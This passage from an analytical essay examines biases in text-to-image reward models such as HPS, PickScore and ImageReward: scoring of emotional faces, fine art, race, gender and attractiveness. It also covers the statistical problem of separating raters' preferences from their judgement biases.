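The two most accurate preference-trained models, PickScore and the first HPS, learned from people who were using image generators themselves, while the others learned from hired raters. People who typed a prompt may care more about getting what they asked for, though the models also differ in other ways.

### Angry faces and real paintings

In a narrower test, Guo and colleagues generated pictures of happy people and edited the people to look angry, fearful or sad, aiming to change nothing else. The table shows how often each model scored the edited image higher than the original when the prompt described the negative emotion.

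| Model | Anger | Fear | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 96% | 79% | 95% |
| HPSv2 | 70% | 64% | 88% |
| ImageReward | 55% | 49% | 77% |
| HPSv3 | 19% | 32% | 44% |

This matters for art traditions in which fierce or grieving faces are conventional, such as Tibetan Buddhist painting, which often shows protective deities as wrathful. If HPSv3 scores painted faces as it scores these, it will tend to score a smiling deity above a wrathful one, even when the user asks for a wrathful one.

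Guo and colleagues also scored real art. HPSv3 gave Matisse's *Luxe, Calme et Volupté* a score of 1.73, about 3.5 standard deviations below its average for ordinary Nano Banana images, even though the prompt described the painting and named Fauvism, the movement they assign it to. Some reward models scored a set of about 10,000 artworks below images from early generators such as Stable Diffusion 1.4.

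Reward models learned mostly from generated images, so they may give a photograph of a canvas a low score because it is unfamiliar. Guo and colleagues answer that generators can already imitate these styles, and that training on the reward will discourage the styles whatever the reason for the low scores. This is a good answer about the effects of training, but it doesn't establish that Matisse's paintings score low because of their colours.

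### Are these scores mistakes?

A defender of HPSv3 could say that it is meant to predict what a typical rater would choose, and that typical raters may well choose clear, cheerful pictures whatever the prompt. Guo and colleagues asked only which image fitted the prompt, not which one people preferred.

Guo and colleagues, who put the user's request first, compare such a reward to a machine that sorts pineapples by the generally preferred flavour and throws away the sour one a customer ordered. The comparison is convincing for a reward that trains a generator, whose users write their own prompts, but less convincing for a general ranking.

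The study's prompts asked for faults such as blur and poor lighting, and none asked for a particular cultural tradition. The results make it likely that a reward will also override a request for flat perspective, for example, but confirming this would need a separate test with images that specialists consider good examples of that style.

Tests of image generators give some evidence that the scores affect the images that generators make. DanceFlux, a version of FLUX tuned with HPSv2.1 and CLIP, produced an image that fitted the rewritten prompt better than the ordinary image did for 36% of prompts, compared with 56% for the FLUX version it was tuned from. Tuning Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with PickScore changed the success rate only from 71% to 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. HPSv2.1 was worse than PickScore at recognising unattractive images on request, and the generator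 tuned with it also had the larger drop in success at making them.

### Low scores for richly detailed images

Reward models don't always favour conventionally polished images, however. Ba, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* (2025) that reward models built on CLIP or BLIP give unfairly low scores to images with rich detail. They had a language model expand 800 prompts with details of style, texture and atmosphere, then used six generators to make images from both versions of each prompt.

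Their explanation starts from how CLIP compares an image with a text. They approximate its score as

score ≈ shared information / √(information in the text × information in the image)

Suppose the text contains 4 units of information and the image shows all of them. If the image contains 16 units in total, the score is 4 / √(4 × 16) = 0.50. If it contains 25, the score falls to 4 / √(4 × 25) = 0.40, although nothing that the prompt requested is missing. (The units are invented, and CLIP doesn't calculate information in this way, so the formula is more of an analogy than a derivation.)

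The preference models' scores fell for all six generators. The table shows three of the generators, with the score for images from the plain prompt first and from the expanded prompt second.

| Generator | ImageReward | PickScore | LAION-Aesthetics Predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.188 → −0.078 | 20.69 → 20.40 | 5.88 → 6.17 |
| SDXL | 0.719 → 0.687 | 21.85 → 21.79 | 6.45 → 6.86 |
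| FLUX.1-dev | 0.982 → 0.967 | 22.02 → 21.90 | 6.64 → 6.85 |

Most of the drops are small. PickScore is on the Bradley-Terry scale, so its drop of 0.12 for FLUX.1-dev corresponds to a 47% chance that a person would choose the richer image. The chance is 43% for Stable Diffusion 1.5, but that old generator may also have left out parts of the prompt when it had more to draw.

A second test by Ba and colleagues seems to contradict the first, but it is a less fair comparison. It paired richly detailed images with images that users had chosen in Pick-a-Pic. PickScore scored the richer image higher in 75% of pairs, HPSv2 in 72% and ImageReward in 58%. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, a newer generator, made all the rich images, so the rewards may have responded to better anatomy or sharper rendering. In the first test, which used six generators, the same generator made both images in each pair.

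The low scores are errors only if people prefer the richer images, which Ba and colleagues assume. Experts checked that a sample of the expanded prompts and images met the requirements, but that check doesn't show which images people prefer. Ba and colleagues also cite the aesthetic predictor's rising scores as a sign of human preference. Those scores can't settle the question, because Taylor and colleagues traced the aesthetic preferences the predictor reflects to photographers and AI enthusiasts.

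"Rich" also had a particular meaning here, as one expanded prompt asks for cinematic post-processing and a gradient background. A reward that always favoured such additions would be worse for a sparse ink landscape. But if the explanation is right, a CLIP-based reward could give a lower score to an image of a Hindu wedding because it includes a sacred fire that the prompt didn't mention. An auditor has to check which details a reward penalises, because a general finding about detail could help one tradition and harm another.

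### Matched images of people

Abdel Magid and colleagues came closest to an experiment. They used three existing datasets of generated images, grouped into sets that vary people's race or gender but keep other features roughly constant. CausalFace contains faces, while SocialCounterfactuals and PAIRS show people in settings such as workplaces. They tested rewards including PickScore, ImageReward, HPS, VQAScore and CLIP, with prompts such as "a photo of a competent person" and "a photo of a nurse".

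For each reward, dataset and prompt, they fitted the regression

score = β₀ + β₁ × race + β₂ × gender + β₃ × race × gender + error

after converting the scores to standard deviations. An invented example with two races shows what the terms mean. Suppose that, for one prompt, White men average 0.2, White women 0.5, and Black men and Black women both 0.1. Let race be 1 for Black people and gender be 1 for women, with 0 otherwise. Then β₀ is 0.2, β₁ is −0.1 and β₂ is 0.3. These would predict 0.4 for Black women, so β₃ has to be −0.3. The women's advantage in this example exists only among White people, and a regression without the last term would miss that.

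Abdel Magid and colleagues treated a coefficient as evidence of bias if its p-value was below 0.05. Even if no reward had any bias, one coefficient in twenty would pass that test by chance, and they tested many combinations of prompts, rewards and datasets. Consistent direction and size are therefore more informative than the number of significant results.

They also ranked the races within each matched set and averaged the ranks. HPS and ImageReward put White people first and Asian people last. CLIP generally put Black people last. VQAScore ranked White people highest for positive prompts but much lower for negative ones, where they fell below Black people. Ranks reveal a consistent order, but a tiny difference in score affects them as much as a large one.

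Occupations produced the largest differences between men and women. Among the 30 prompts with the biggest gender gaps, an average of 27.4 named an occupation, though this is less striking if most of the prompts did. For each occupation, the researchers compared the gender coefficient with the share of women in the job according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Rewards tended to give higher scores to the gender that holds the majority in a job. The pattern wasn't symmetrical, since men also scored higher for many jobs in which women are the majority.

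The effect was weaker in SocialCounterfactuals, where uniforms and backgrounds also indicate the job. When an image shows only a face, the reward seems to depend more on who usually does the job. The prompt "a photo of a nurse" fits a man as well as a woman, though users might expect higher scores for women because more nurses are women. If a program kept only the highest-scoring image for each prompt, nearly all the nurses it showed would be women, rather than just a majority.

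### Flaws in the matched sets

The images might differ in quality as well as in the stray earrings and backgrounds that Abdel Magid and colleagues acknowledge. If a dataset's generator produced White faces with fewer flaws, a reward that responded only to flaws would still rank White people first. Finding the same order in several datasets makes this explanation less likely but doesn't exclude it, because different generators could share the weakness.

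Changing the prompt while keeping the images fixed gives a better control. Take images A and B from one matched set and two prompts, p and q. The quantity

[R(A, p) − R(B, p)] − [R(A, q) − R(B, q)]

cancels any advantage that A has under both prompts, such as sharper eyes. If a woman's picture beats a man's for "nurse" and loses to it for "handyman", a flaw in one of the pictures can't be the whole reason.

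By this test, the results for occupations and VQAScore's reversal for negative prompts are the strongest evidence in the study. The higher scores that HPS and ImageReward give to images of White people are weaker evidence, because they persist across prompts and a consistent difference in image quality would produce the same pattern. An audit of art traditions could use the same control by scoring an ink painting and an oil painting of the same valley against prompts that name each style, and then against a prompt that names neither.

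### What optimisation does to the person in the picture

Scoring finished images doesn't show how optimising for the reward changes them. To test this, Abdel Magid and colleagues used ReNO, which adjusts the starting noise over 100 steps to increase the reward. A second term in the objective keeps the noise statistically typical.

Each prompt named one of 15 occupations and no race or gender. Generators seldom draw, for example, a Black female pilot from such a prompt, so the researchers first searched for starting noise that would produce people of four racial groups and both genders in every occupation. The search didn't always succeed. They then optimised the noise with each reward on three fast generators and classified the person in the image before and after.

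| Reward | Non-White people reclassified as White |
|---|---|
| HPS | 89.2% |
| ImageReward | 76.1% |
| CLIP | 36.2% |

People who started out White nearly always stayed White. The classifier also labelled more than 39% of the women as men after optimisation with ImageReward, and more than 26% after optimisation with CLIP.

Another set of prompts did specify gender, in phrases such as "a Black female riding a bike". On these prompts, optimising for PickScore had the largest effect, raising the share of images that a classifier flagged as sexual or otherwise unsafe by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. Scoring ordinary images would have revealed little of this, because the undressed figures appeared only when images were optimised for a higher reward.

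### The baseline and the classifier

The racial shift may come from the image generator rather than from bias in the reward. The researchers had to search for unusual noise to get a Black female pilot, so almost any change to that noise might bring back the generator's usual pilot, who is probably White. To estimate such effects, they included a reward called Incompression, which depends only on an image's fine detail and was not trained on any data.

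According to the paper's main text, this baseline maximises fine detail, but the formula in the appendix is 1 minus a measure of fine detail, which would make images smoother. Smoother skin and softer shadows could themselves affect how a classifier labels a face. Abdel Magid and colleagues also concede that a reward based on detail may favour some visual features over others. A better baseline might change the noise by the same amount as HPS does, but in a random direction.

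When the researchers minimised the reward instead, people who weren't White mostly kept their original classification, and with HPS and ImageReward more of the others became Black. The direction of the reward therefore matters, because if any change to the noise led back to a White pilot, minimising the reward should have done so too.

The classifier is the weaker part of the audit. For each combination of race and gender, Abdel Magid and colleagues averaged CLIP's representations of portraits from the Chicago Face Database, whose subjects had stated their own race and gender. They then assigned each generated person to the group with the most similar average. There are only eight groups, so a person who looks Indian or Middle Eastern must be labelled Asian, Black, Latino or White. CLIP's representations also reflect lighting and photographic style. If HPS makes a picture brighter and more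 like a studio portrait, the label could change even if the face hardly does.

The researchers tried skin tone as an alternative and found it too sensitive to lighting, so lighting may also affect the CLIP labels to some extent. Asking people to compare the before and after images would show how many of the 89.2% really look like someone of a different race. The published examples include clear changes of person, so the effect is real, but the exact percentage is less reliable.

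The percentages also do not measure which reward has the strongest racial preference. The settings multiply HPS by 5, ImageReward by 1 and CLIP by 0.01, partly because the rewards' scores have different scales. A reward with a mild preference could therefore change more faces than one with a strong preference if its multiplier were much larger.

### From a difference in score to its cause

The museum audit shows which works a filter would remove, which is enough for a developer deciding whether to use the filter. It doesn't establish which property of an image lowers its score, or which part of the reward's training made it respond that way. Medium, subject, photography and culture vary together, so the developer can't determine from the scores what to repair.

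The unattractive images can narrow the first cause only to a combination of faults. Guo and colleagues didn't use the same starting noise for both images in a pair, so the images also differ in composition. Their edited faces isolate the cause better because little besides the expression should have changed. Matched images can identify race or gender as the cause to the extent that the matching succeeds, and changing the prompt helps account for some of the differences that the matching missed. Optimisation shows that a reward can change the people in a generator's images. The size of the change depends on the combination of reward, generator and settings.

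The comparison with untrained models provides evidence about the second cause. ImageReward's accuracy on the unattractive pairs was about 20 percentage points lower than that of BLIP, the model it builds on. Preference training most likely caused the drop, but it combined particular raters, instructions, prompts and images, and none of these audits varied them one at a time.

With readable criteria, such an experiment would take little compute. A developer could show the same image pairs to raters from two traditions with the same instructions, keep the criteria and the scorer fixed, and fit the weights separately to each group's choices. Any difference between the resulting style gaps, beyond what chance would produce, would have to come from the raters. The obstacle is the number of pairs needed. By the formula given earlier, for a criterion whose score differences have a spread of 0.20,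 the difference between the two groups' weights has a standard error of about 0.9 with 256 pairs. To reduce it to 0.1, each group would have to rate about 20,000 pairs.

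## Telling what people prefer from the bias of their judgements

Suppose a developer runs that experiment and finds that raters from one tradition put much more weight on realistic lighting. The raters would then be the cause of the style gap, but it would still be unclear whether they enjoy such lighting more or whether the way they judge images, such as checking the lighting first, pulls their choices away from what they enjoy. A reward model should arguably reproduce only the enjoyment, but the raters' choices mix it with the effects of how they judge.

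### Different explanations for the same choices

Let u be how much more a person likes image A than image B, and let b be the push that bias gives towards A. With both on the Bradley-Terry scale,

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u + b)))

If 73% of raters choose a cinematic rendering over an equally suitable ink painting, then u + b = 1. Each row of this table fits that result perfectly.

| Explanation | Liking u | Bias b | Share choosing the rendering | Share without the bias |
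|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters like the rendering more | 1.0 | 0 | 73% | 73% |
| Raters like both equally | 0 | 1.0 | 73% | 50% |
| Raters like the painting more | −0.5 | 1.5 | 73% | 38% |

Each criterion's fitted weight is the sum of how much raters like the quality and how much it biases their judgements. A million more choices would make the estimate of that sum more precise but wouldn't help separate the two parts.

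Better ways of collecting choices can separate stable disagreement from random clicking. If 60 of 100 raters choose image A over image B, those 60 may firmly prefer A and the other 40 firmly prefer B, or many may have seen no difference and clicked at random. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous forced choices can't distinguish such cases. Asking the same rater twice shows how much of the disagreement is stable, and letting raters abstain shows how many have no clear preference. But asking twice can't separate a stable preference from a stable bias, because both lead the rater to make the same choice again.

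Developers can remove a bias when everyone agrees that it is one. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) reports that people comparing images for aesthetic quality chose the first image between 52.8% and 70.0% of the time, depending on the person. If the order is random, a rate of 70% is a bias of 0.85 in log-odds towards the first image. A developer can subtract it, because nobody thinks that an image is better for being shown first. That judgement comes from outside the data, and people don't agree in the same way on whether a preference for cinematic lighting or attractive faces is a bias.

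### Armstrong and Mindermann's result

A general version of the problem comes from Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. The observed behaviour π must satisfy

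p(R) = π

They then assume the observer knows π perfectly. For a rater, this would mean knowing which image the person would choose from every possible pair. Even then, any reward function is compatible with the behaviour, because a planner can produce π regardless of R.

A rater who always chooses the image with cinematic lighting may have no preferences and be blindly following a rule. She may also want to make exactly these choices and make them without error, or want to avoid all of them and get it wrong every time. These explanations sound absurd, and people naturally prefer the simplest one that fits her choices.

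Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. A program for any pair that fits the behaviour can also compute the behaviour by applying the planner p to the reward R, and each absurd explanation then needs only a few more instructions. The absurd explanations are therefore always nearly as simple as the simplest one available. The reward −R, paired with a planner that flips the sign of whatever reward it receives, also produces the same behaviour and adds about two minus signs to the program. Simplicity therefore gives almost no reason to conclude that the rater likes cinematic lighting rather than hates it.

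They also argue that a sensible explanation would be longer than the absurd explanations, because it has to specify the size of every bias in every situation. An irrelevant number, for instance, sways what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This step, which they present as a conjecture, is the weakest part of the argument. A sensible explanation can be very long and still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour. If people do pursue their wants imperfectly, the shortest program might work the same way, and the absurd explanations would be slightly longer because they would have to contain it. The argument also seems too broad, because the same reasoning would imply that physicists could never separate the laws of nature from the initial conditions, since a "law" can always be a list of everything that happens.

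These objections weaken the conjecture, but they do less against the reversed pair. A strict search for the shortest program would have to choose between liking and hating based on two minus signs, and the result might depend on whether the programming language represents goals as rewards or costs.

Another reply is that people give evidence of their preferences beyond their choices. A rater can say that she clicked too fast and would rather have had the ink painting. Developers should collect such statements, but a statement is also behaviour, and using it as evidence means assuming that she is sincere and knows her own taste. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions "normative assumptions" and think that people rely on them whenever they judge one another's motives. They add that these judgements vary between cultures, and cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the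 same behaviour in systematically different ways. An auditor who calls a taste for glossy light a bias is therefore relying on assumptions that may be specific to one culture.

The ambiguity arises even when people are rational. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) restates an older proof that, for sequences of decisions, many reward functions produce the same near-rational behaviour unless the analyst adds further structure.

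Some assumption is therefore necessary. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested two possible assumptions. They simulated agents with known faults, such as short-sightedness or overconfidence, that moved around a grid to collect rewards, and trained a neural network to learn how each agent planned. One method assumed that the agent was close to optimal. Another trained the network first on tasks whose true rewards were known, then used what it had learned about the agent's faults to infer the rewards in the remaining tasks. Learning the faults could work better than assuming the wrong ones. However, the network planned less accurately than an exact calculation, and the resulting loss was far larger than the gain from learning the faults.

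The image-rating counterpart of a task with known rewards is a pair of images for which everyone accepts one answer as correct. Such pairs help only if raters judge them the same way they judge other pairs.

### Which criteria are fair?

People who design psychological tests have long faced the same difficulty. One group may do worse on a maths question because it knows less maths, or because the question uses words that its members rarely hear. Differential item functioning means that people from different groups have different chances of answering a question correctly although they have the same ability. Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, write the log-odds of a correct answer as

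a × θ + d + δ

where θ is the person's ability, a is how strongly the question depends on ability, d is how easy it is, and δ is the extra advantage that it gives to one group. Now add c to the ability of everyone in that group and subtract a × c from each question's δ. Every prediction stays the same, so the answers can't show whether the group is more able or the questions favour it. Testers usually resolve this by choosing an anchor, a question that they assume to be fair.

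Image criteria are closely analogous to test questions, with images in place of people and quality in place of ability. The next table uses a numerical example from Wallin and Huang, with invented image criteria instead of the test questions. In the "true" column, photographs and ink paintings are equally good on average, and two of the five criteria favour photographs.

| Criterion | True advantage for photographs | Advantage if texture is the anchor |
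|---|---|---|
| Match to the prompt | 0 | −0.8 |
| Requested objects | 0 | −0.8 |
| Composition | 0 | −0.8 |
| Lighting | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| Texture | 0.8 | 0 |
| Photographs' average lead in quality | 0 | 0.8 |

Both columns predict the same scores. An auditor who wrongly assumed that the texture criterion was unbiased would conclude that the photographs were better images and that the other four criteria were biased against them.

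Some methods avoid choosing an anchor by shifting all the advantages by the same amount to minimise the total of their absolute values. This makes the median zero, which gives the true answer here because three of the five criteria are fair. If composition also favoured photographs by 0.5, the median before shifting would be 0.5. The method would then wrongly treat photographs as better in quality and the two remaining fair criteria as biased against them. It therefore needs most of the criteria to be fair, which is doubtful when several of them reward sharpness, texture, lighting and polish.

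Comparisons between criteria don't need an anchor. In both columns, lighting favours photographs by 0.6 more than composition does. An auditor can safely report that difference, but it doesn't show which of the two criteria is biased.

### An experiment with faces

Mannering and colleagues' study of faces is the most direct attempt in work on image rewards to separate people's preferences from bias in their judgements. They recruited 51 people through the survey platform Prolific and kept the answers of 47. Each person ranked 20 sets of four faces after reading one of two instructions, either to judge "image fidelity/quality", to which attractiveness should be irrelevant, or to follow "your aesthetic preference". Everyone read that the faces were AI-generated, although half were photographs of real people. Participants then rated each face from 0 to 100 for attractiveness, trustworthiness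 and familiarity.

The main test used only the two real photographs in each set, so that generator errors couldn't explain the ranking. For each participant, Mannering and colleagues subtracted the attractiveness of the lower-ranked photograph from that of the higher-ranked one, then averaged the differences over all sets. The averages were above zero under both the fidelity instruction (p = 0.0018) and the aesthetic preference instruction (p = 0.0006), and were larger under the aesthetic one (p = 0.028). Trustworthy faces also tended to rank higher, though the evidence was weaker, and familiar faces did not.

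Asking about fidelity reduced the effect without removing it, so wording matters. But the p-values don't show how large the effect was, and the order of the tasks could also explain it. People rated attractiveness after ranking the same faces, as Mannering and colleagues acknowledge, and may have given higher ratings to faces they had already placed first.

### A simulated leaderboard

Public leaderboards rank image generators by people's choices between pairs of images. Many use Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a gap of g points means that the higher-rated side wins with a probability of

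1 / (1 + 10^(−g/400))

Mannering and colleagues used their participants' rankings to simulate a contest between real photographs and generated faces. In one version, the researchers paired the less attractive real face from each set with the more attractive generated face. In the other, they paired the more attractive real face with the less attractive generated one. Both sides started at 1500 points, and the researchers averaged the results of 10,000 runs with the comparisons in random order.

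| Instruction | Generated faces' lead when they are more attractive | Real faces' lead when they are more attractive |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | 117 | −3 |
| Aesthetic preference | 131 | 24 |
| Both together | 124 | 12 |

A lead of 124 points means winning 67% of comparisons, or a difference in reward of 0.71 on the Bradley-Terry scale. The attractiveness gap is larger in the first column, where the generated faces were 34 points more attractive on average, than in the second, where the real faces were 10 points more attractive. A straight line through the two fidelity results would put the generated faces about 29 points ahead when both sides are equally attractive. This estimate is crude because it uses only two values, but it suggests that raters who were asked about fidelity gave real photographs no credit for being real.

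Mannering and colleagues chose the pairs to produce a large contrast, and they describe the result as a vulnerability rather than a measurement of any existing leaderboard. But generated faces may have some of this advantage without selection. In *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces*, participants found AI-generated faces more attractive than human ones, while an earlier study of computer-generated faces had found the opposite.

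### Error or honest answer?

The case for calling this a bias is strongest under the fidelity instruction. A face does not become a more faithful image by being prettier, so raters who ranked by attractiveness were answering a different question. They could probably have done better. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, people judged real faces to be real more often than faces from diffusion models, the type of generator that Mannering and colleagues used. (Those participants were looking for fakes, whereas these believed that every face was one.)

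Raters might also believe that attractive faces look more realistic. In *Too beautiful to be fake*, 150 people judged 109 photographs of real faces after being told that some were AI-generated. PsyPost's *Attractiveness shapes beliefs about whether faces are real or AI-generated, study finds* reports that men were more likely to judge attractive faces as real, while women were more likely to judge both very attractive and very unattractive faces as real. But PsyPost's *People worse at detecting AI faces are more confident in their ability* (2023) describes an experiment with 610 people in which attractive faces were less likely to be judged human. Almost anyone would call a mistaken belief about realism a bias, but the evidence doesn't establish that raters hold one.

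There are two reasons to be more lenient even here. The instruction used the phrase "fidelity/quality", and a person can reasonably take "quality" to include how pleasing a picture is. Also, the two photographs in the main test were probably about equally faithful, and the participants had to rank them anyway. Breaking a tie in favour of the prettier face is a much smaller fault than overlooking a visible flaw. The researchers could have told the two faults apart by allowing ties.

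Raters given the aesthetic instruction do not seem to have made an error. They were asked what they liked, and they answered truthfully by ranking the faces they found attractive higher. The same is true of Pick-a-Pic's users, who had a similar instruction. One can object to the question, or to training a generator on the answers, without faulting the raters' judgement.

The fidelity result can be used to measure the bias and subtract it only if attractiveness misleads people equally under both instructions and people asked about fidelity set aside what they like. In the first column of the table, the subtraction would count 117 of the 131 points as bias and leave 14 as preference. But if people asked about fidelity took "quality" to mean "pleasing", most of the 117 points could be preference. The subtraction uses the fidelity instruction as an anchor, which has to be assumed fair, as an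 anchor in a test does.

Goldin and Reck (2020), in *Revealed-Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, show that under certain assumptions economists can identify the preferences of people whose choices don't change with the wording of a question. In an invented example, 100 raters judge a pair of faces under both instructions. Fifty choose the more attractive face both times, 20 choose the other face both times, and 30 switch. Of the consistent raters, 71% prefer the more attractive face. For all 100, the share is between 50% and 80%, depending on what the 30 really prefer. Mannering and colleagues' participants each saw only one instruction, so we can't tell who would have switched. A rater whom attractiveness misleads under both wordings would also count as consistent.

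### From raters to reward models

Reward models trained on such choices also favour attractive faces. In Mannering and colleagues' face-editing test of 40 attributes, the correlation between the attractiveness edit and the reward was 0.68 for HPSv2.1, 0.64 for PickScore, 0.52 for HPSv3, 0.49 for MPS and 0.30 for ImageReward. Attractiveness had the strongest correlation of any attribute for all of these models except ImageReward. It was not among the top five for CLIP or the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, neither of which was trained on preference pairs.

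The instructions to ImageReward's raters stressed fidelity, so its low figure is consistent with the effect of instruction wording in the experiment. When a language model wrote a caption for each image, ImageReward's correlation disappeared, while most of the others shrank. This evidence is only suggestive, because ImageReward also differs from the other models in its raters, its training images and the model it builds on.

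The editing tool may have changed more than attractiveness, so the researchers also scored unedited photographs with HPSv3, whose training data included real images. The correlation between score and attractiveness was 0.35 on each of two datasets. They then regressed the score on the facial attributes, with the same kind of L1 penalty as in AutoRubric-T2I, and raised the penalty until every attribute had dropped out. Attractiveness stayed in the longest, up to a penalty of 0.63. The attribute that stayed in second longest, wearing a hat, dropped out at 0.25.

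Attractiveness ranking first adds little, because with standardised attributes the last one left in the regression is always the one that individually correlates most strongly with the score. Its distance from second place is more informative, since it means that no other attribute predicted much once attractiveness was in the regression. Still, people label a face "attractive" after taking in the whole of it, so the label may summarise youth, symmetry, make-up and flattering light, and the reward may respond to any of these.

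The test with an unattractive face avoids most of this uncertainty. Mannering and colleagues gave several generators the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face" and used ReNO to adjust the starting noise for 20 steps, with HPSv2.1 as the reward. A separate model rated the attractiveness of the results from 0 to 1. The average rating rose from 0.15 to 0.87 for PixArt-α and from 0.49 to 0.69 for SDXL-Turbo, so HPSv2.1 rewarded images for departing from the request. Because the prompt states what the user wants, the reward is wrong for this user even if the raters truly prefer attractive faces.

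### A correction and its target

Mannering and colleagues also propose a way to remove the effect from finished scores. If S is the original score and A is the face's predicted attractiveness, the corrected score is

Ŝ = S + β₀ × A + β₁

where β₀ will normally be negative. Suppose β₀ is −2 and β₁ is zero. A face with a score of 10.0 and an attractiveness of 0.9 drops to 8.2, while one with a score of 9.5 and an attractiveness of 0.4 drops only to 8.7 and takes the lead.

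The two numbers β₀ and β₁ are chosen to minimise

(S − Ŝ)² + λ × I(A; Ŝ)

averaged over images in the first part. I(A; Ŝ) is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing a face's attractiveness helps to predict its corrected score. It is zero only when the two are independent. The squared difference keeps the corrected scores close to the originals, and λ sets the balance between the two aims.

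For each generator, the researchers fitted the correction on 1,000 images and tested it on another 9,000. With HPSv3 and Stable Diffusion 3.5, the correlation between attractiveness and reward fell from 0.33 to 0.09. Results were similar for PickScore, HPSv2.1 and MPS and for four other generators, with no remaining correlation above 0.11. The method needs few resources and clearly reduces the correlation as intended.

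None of the test prompts mentioned attractiveness, and for such prompts Mannering and colleagues want the score to be independent of it. The raters' choices can't establish that the score should be independent. If liking an attractive face is a legitimate preference, a correlation of 0.33 may be right and the correction makes the reward less accurate. Developers who accept every number in the study could still differ on whether to correct the score, depending on its use. One who wants to predict which portrait people will choose for a profile page should leave the score alone, while one who wants to compare the fidelity of generators has good reason to remove the effect.

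Making the score independent of attractiveness can also remove too much. If a generator draws fewer misshapen eyes on conventionally attractive faces, those faces partly deserve their higher scores, and the correction removes the deserved part too. The attractiveness predictor was also trained on people's ratings, so its errors and its raters' ideal of beauty affect the corrected score. And because the formula doesn't take the prompt into account, a developer would have to switch it off for prompts that request an attractive face, or it would penalise images for complying.

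A narrow ideal of beauty can harm people, and few users lose anything if a score ignores attractiveness. It is harder to judge whether a score should also ignore people's taste in lighting.

### A taste for cinematic lighting

AutoRubric-T2I gives a weight of 1.52 to its criterion for realistic and sophisticated lighting, which lists cinematic light as one example. Two of Kao and colleagues' other tables contain similar criteria, one for physically consistent light with realistic shadows and reflections (1.18) and one for "professional photography standards, such as cinematic lighting" (0.95). Apart from the scorer's errors and overlapping criteria, at least three accounts of the raters could explain a weight of about 1.5. The splits below are invented.

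| Account of the raters | Liking | Habit | Misread instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| They enjoy cinematic light | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| They use lighting as a quick test of quality | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0 |
| They think the task is to reward professional polish | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

All three explanations predict the same choices, but the developer should respond to each differently. If the raters enjoy the light, the weight is accurate for them, though perhaps not for anyone else. If they misread the guideline, the developer should rewrite it and collect new choices.

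Habit could inflate the weight on lighting even for raters who do care about it. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) simulates respondents who decide by their top priority first instead of weighing everything together. In these simulations, the fitted model gives that priority more weight than the respondents do. Similarly, a rater who cares only slightly more about lighting than about composition might judge the lighting first and choose on that alone.

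Trade-offs can show whether raters are applying such a rule. A developer could keep the difference in lighting fixed and make the better-lit image worse in other ways, for example by leaving out one, two or all three of the reeds requested in the prompt. If raters weigh lighting against accuracy, they should choose the better-lit image less often as more reeds go missing. If they choose it 75% of the time however many reeds are missing, they are probably applying a rule.

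Misread instructions are the easiest explanation to test, because the developer controls the instructions. Half the raters could receive the usual guideline and half a version explaining that flat or even light may be deliberate. All of them could then say in their own words what they were supposed to judge. The images in each pair should differ in little besides lighting. If their lighting scores differ by 0.5 in every pair, 1,600 choices under each guideline would give a standard error of about 0.1 for each weight and about 0.14 for the difference between the weights. A drop from 1.5 to 0.5 would then be easy to detect. It would show that the wording had contributed to the weight, although the new wording might itself have pushed raters towards flat light.

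Pairs with an agreed correct answer could help measure raters' habits. For example, a cinematic image is wrong for a prompt that asks for a woodblock print in flat colour without shadows. Suppose lighting still has a weight of 0.9 in such pairs. If habit has the same effect in all other pairs, the developer can subtract 0.9 from 1.5 and attribute the remaining 0.6 to liking. This works only when raters know that matching the request matters most. Under HPD v2's guideline, which prioritised looks, the cinematic image could have been the correct answer.

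Evidence that people really like something has to come from choices that matter to them, or from reflection. Raters could pick a print to keep, or judge the same pairs again a week later without time pressure. The developer could also show them a pattern in their choices, such as picking the more dramatic light in 18 of 20 pairs, and ask whether they would want a generator to follow it. A taste that holds up in all these tests should count as a preference, assuming people's considered answers are better evidence of what they want than their quick ones.

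Some tastes are both habits and preferences. A person who grew up with films lit this way may look at the lighting first, enjoy it, and stand by every choice a week later. The same person might have come to love ink painting if they had grown up with other films. Wang and He's results for adolescents with wider exposure to art fit this, though the correlation doesn't prove that exposure changed their taste. A reward model can be trained to match the taste people have or to predict the taste they would acquire, and their choices between images can't determine which it should do.

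## One reward for raters who disagree

Even if a developer removed every bias from the raters' judgements, so that each choice showed only what the rater enjoys, a style could still lose because the raters who like it are outnumbered.

### A loss without an error

Take pairs of images that set a photographic picture against an equally suitable Persian miniature. Raters in group A choose the photographic image 70% of the time, and raters in group B choose it 10% of the time. All of them report their taste sincerely, and the developer fits one reward to everyone's choices. If 80% of the raters come from group A, the share of choices for the photographic image is

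0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.58

| Raters from group A | Choices for the photographic image | Fitted gap in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70% | 0.85 |
| 80% | 58% | 0.32 |
| 60% | 46% | −0.16 |
| 0% | 10% | −2.20 |

The miniature loses in the second row and wins in the third, although the rows differ only in which raters the developer recruited. The sign changes when two thirds of the raters come from group A.

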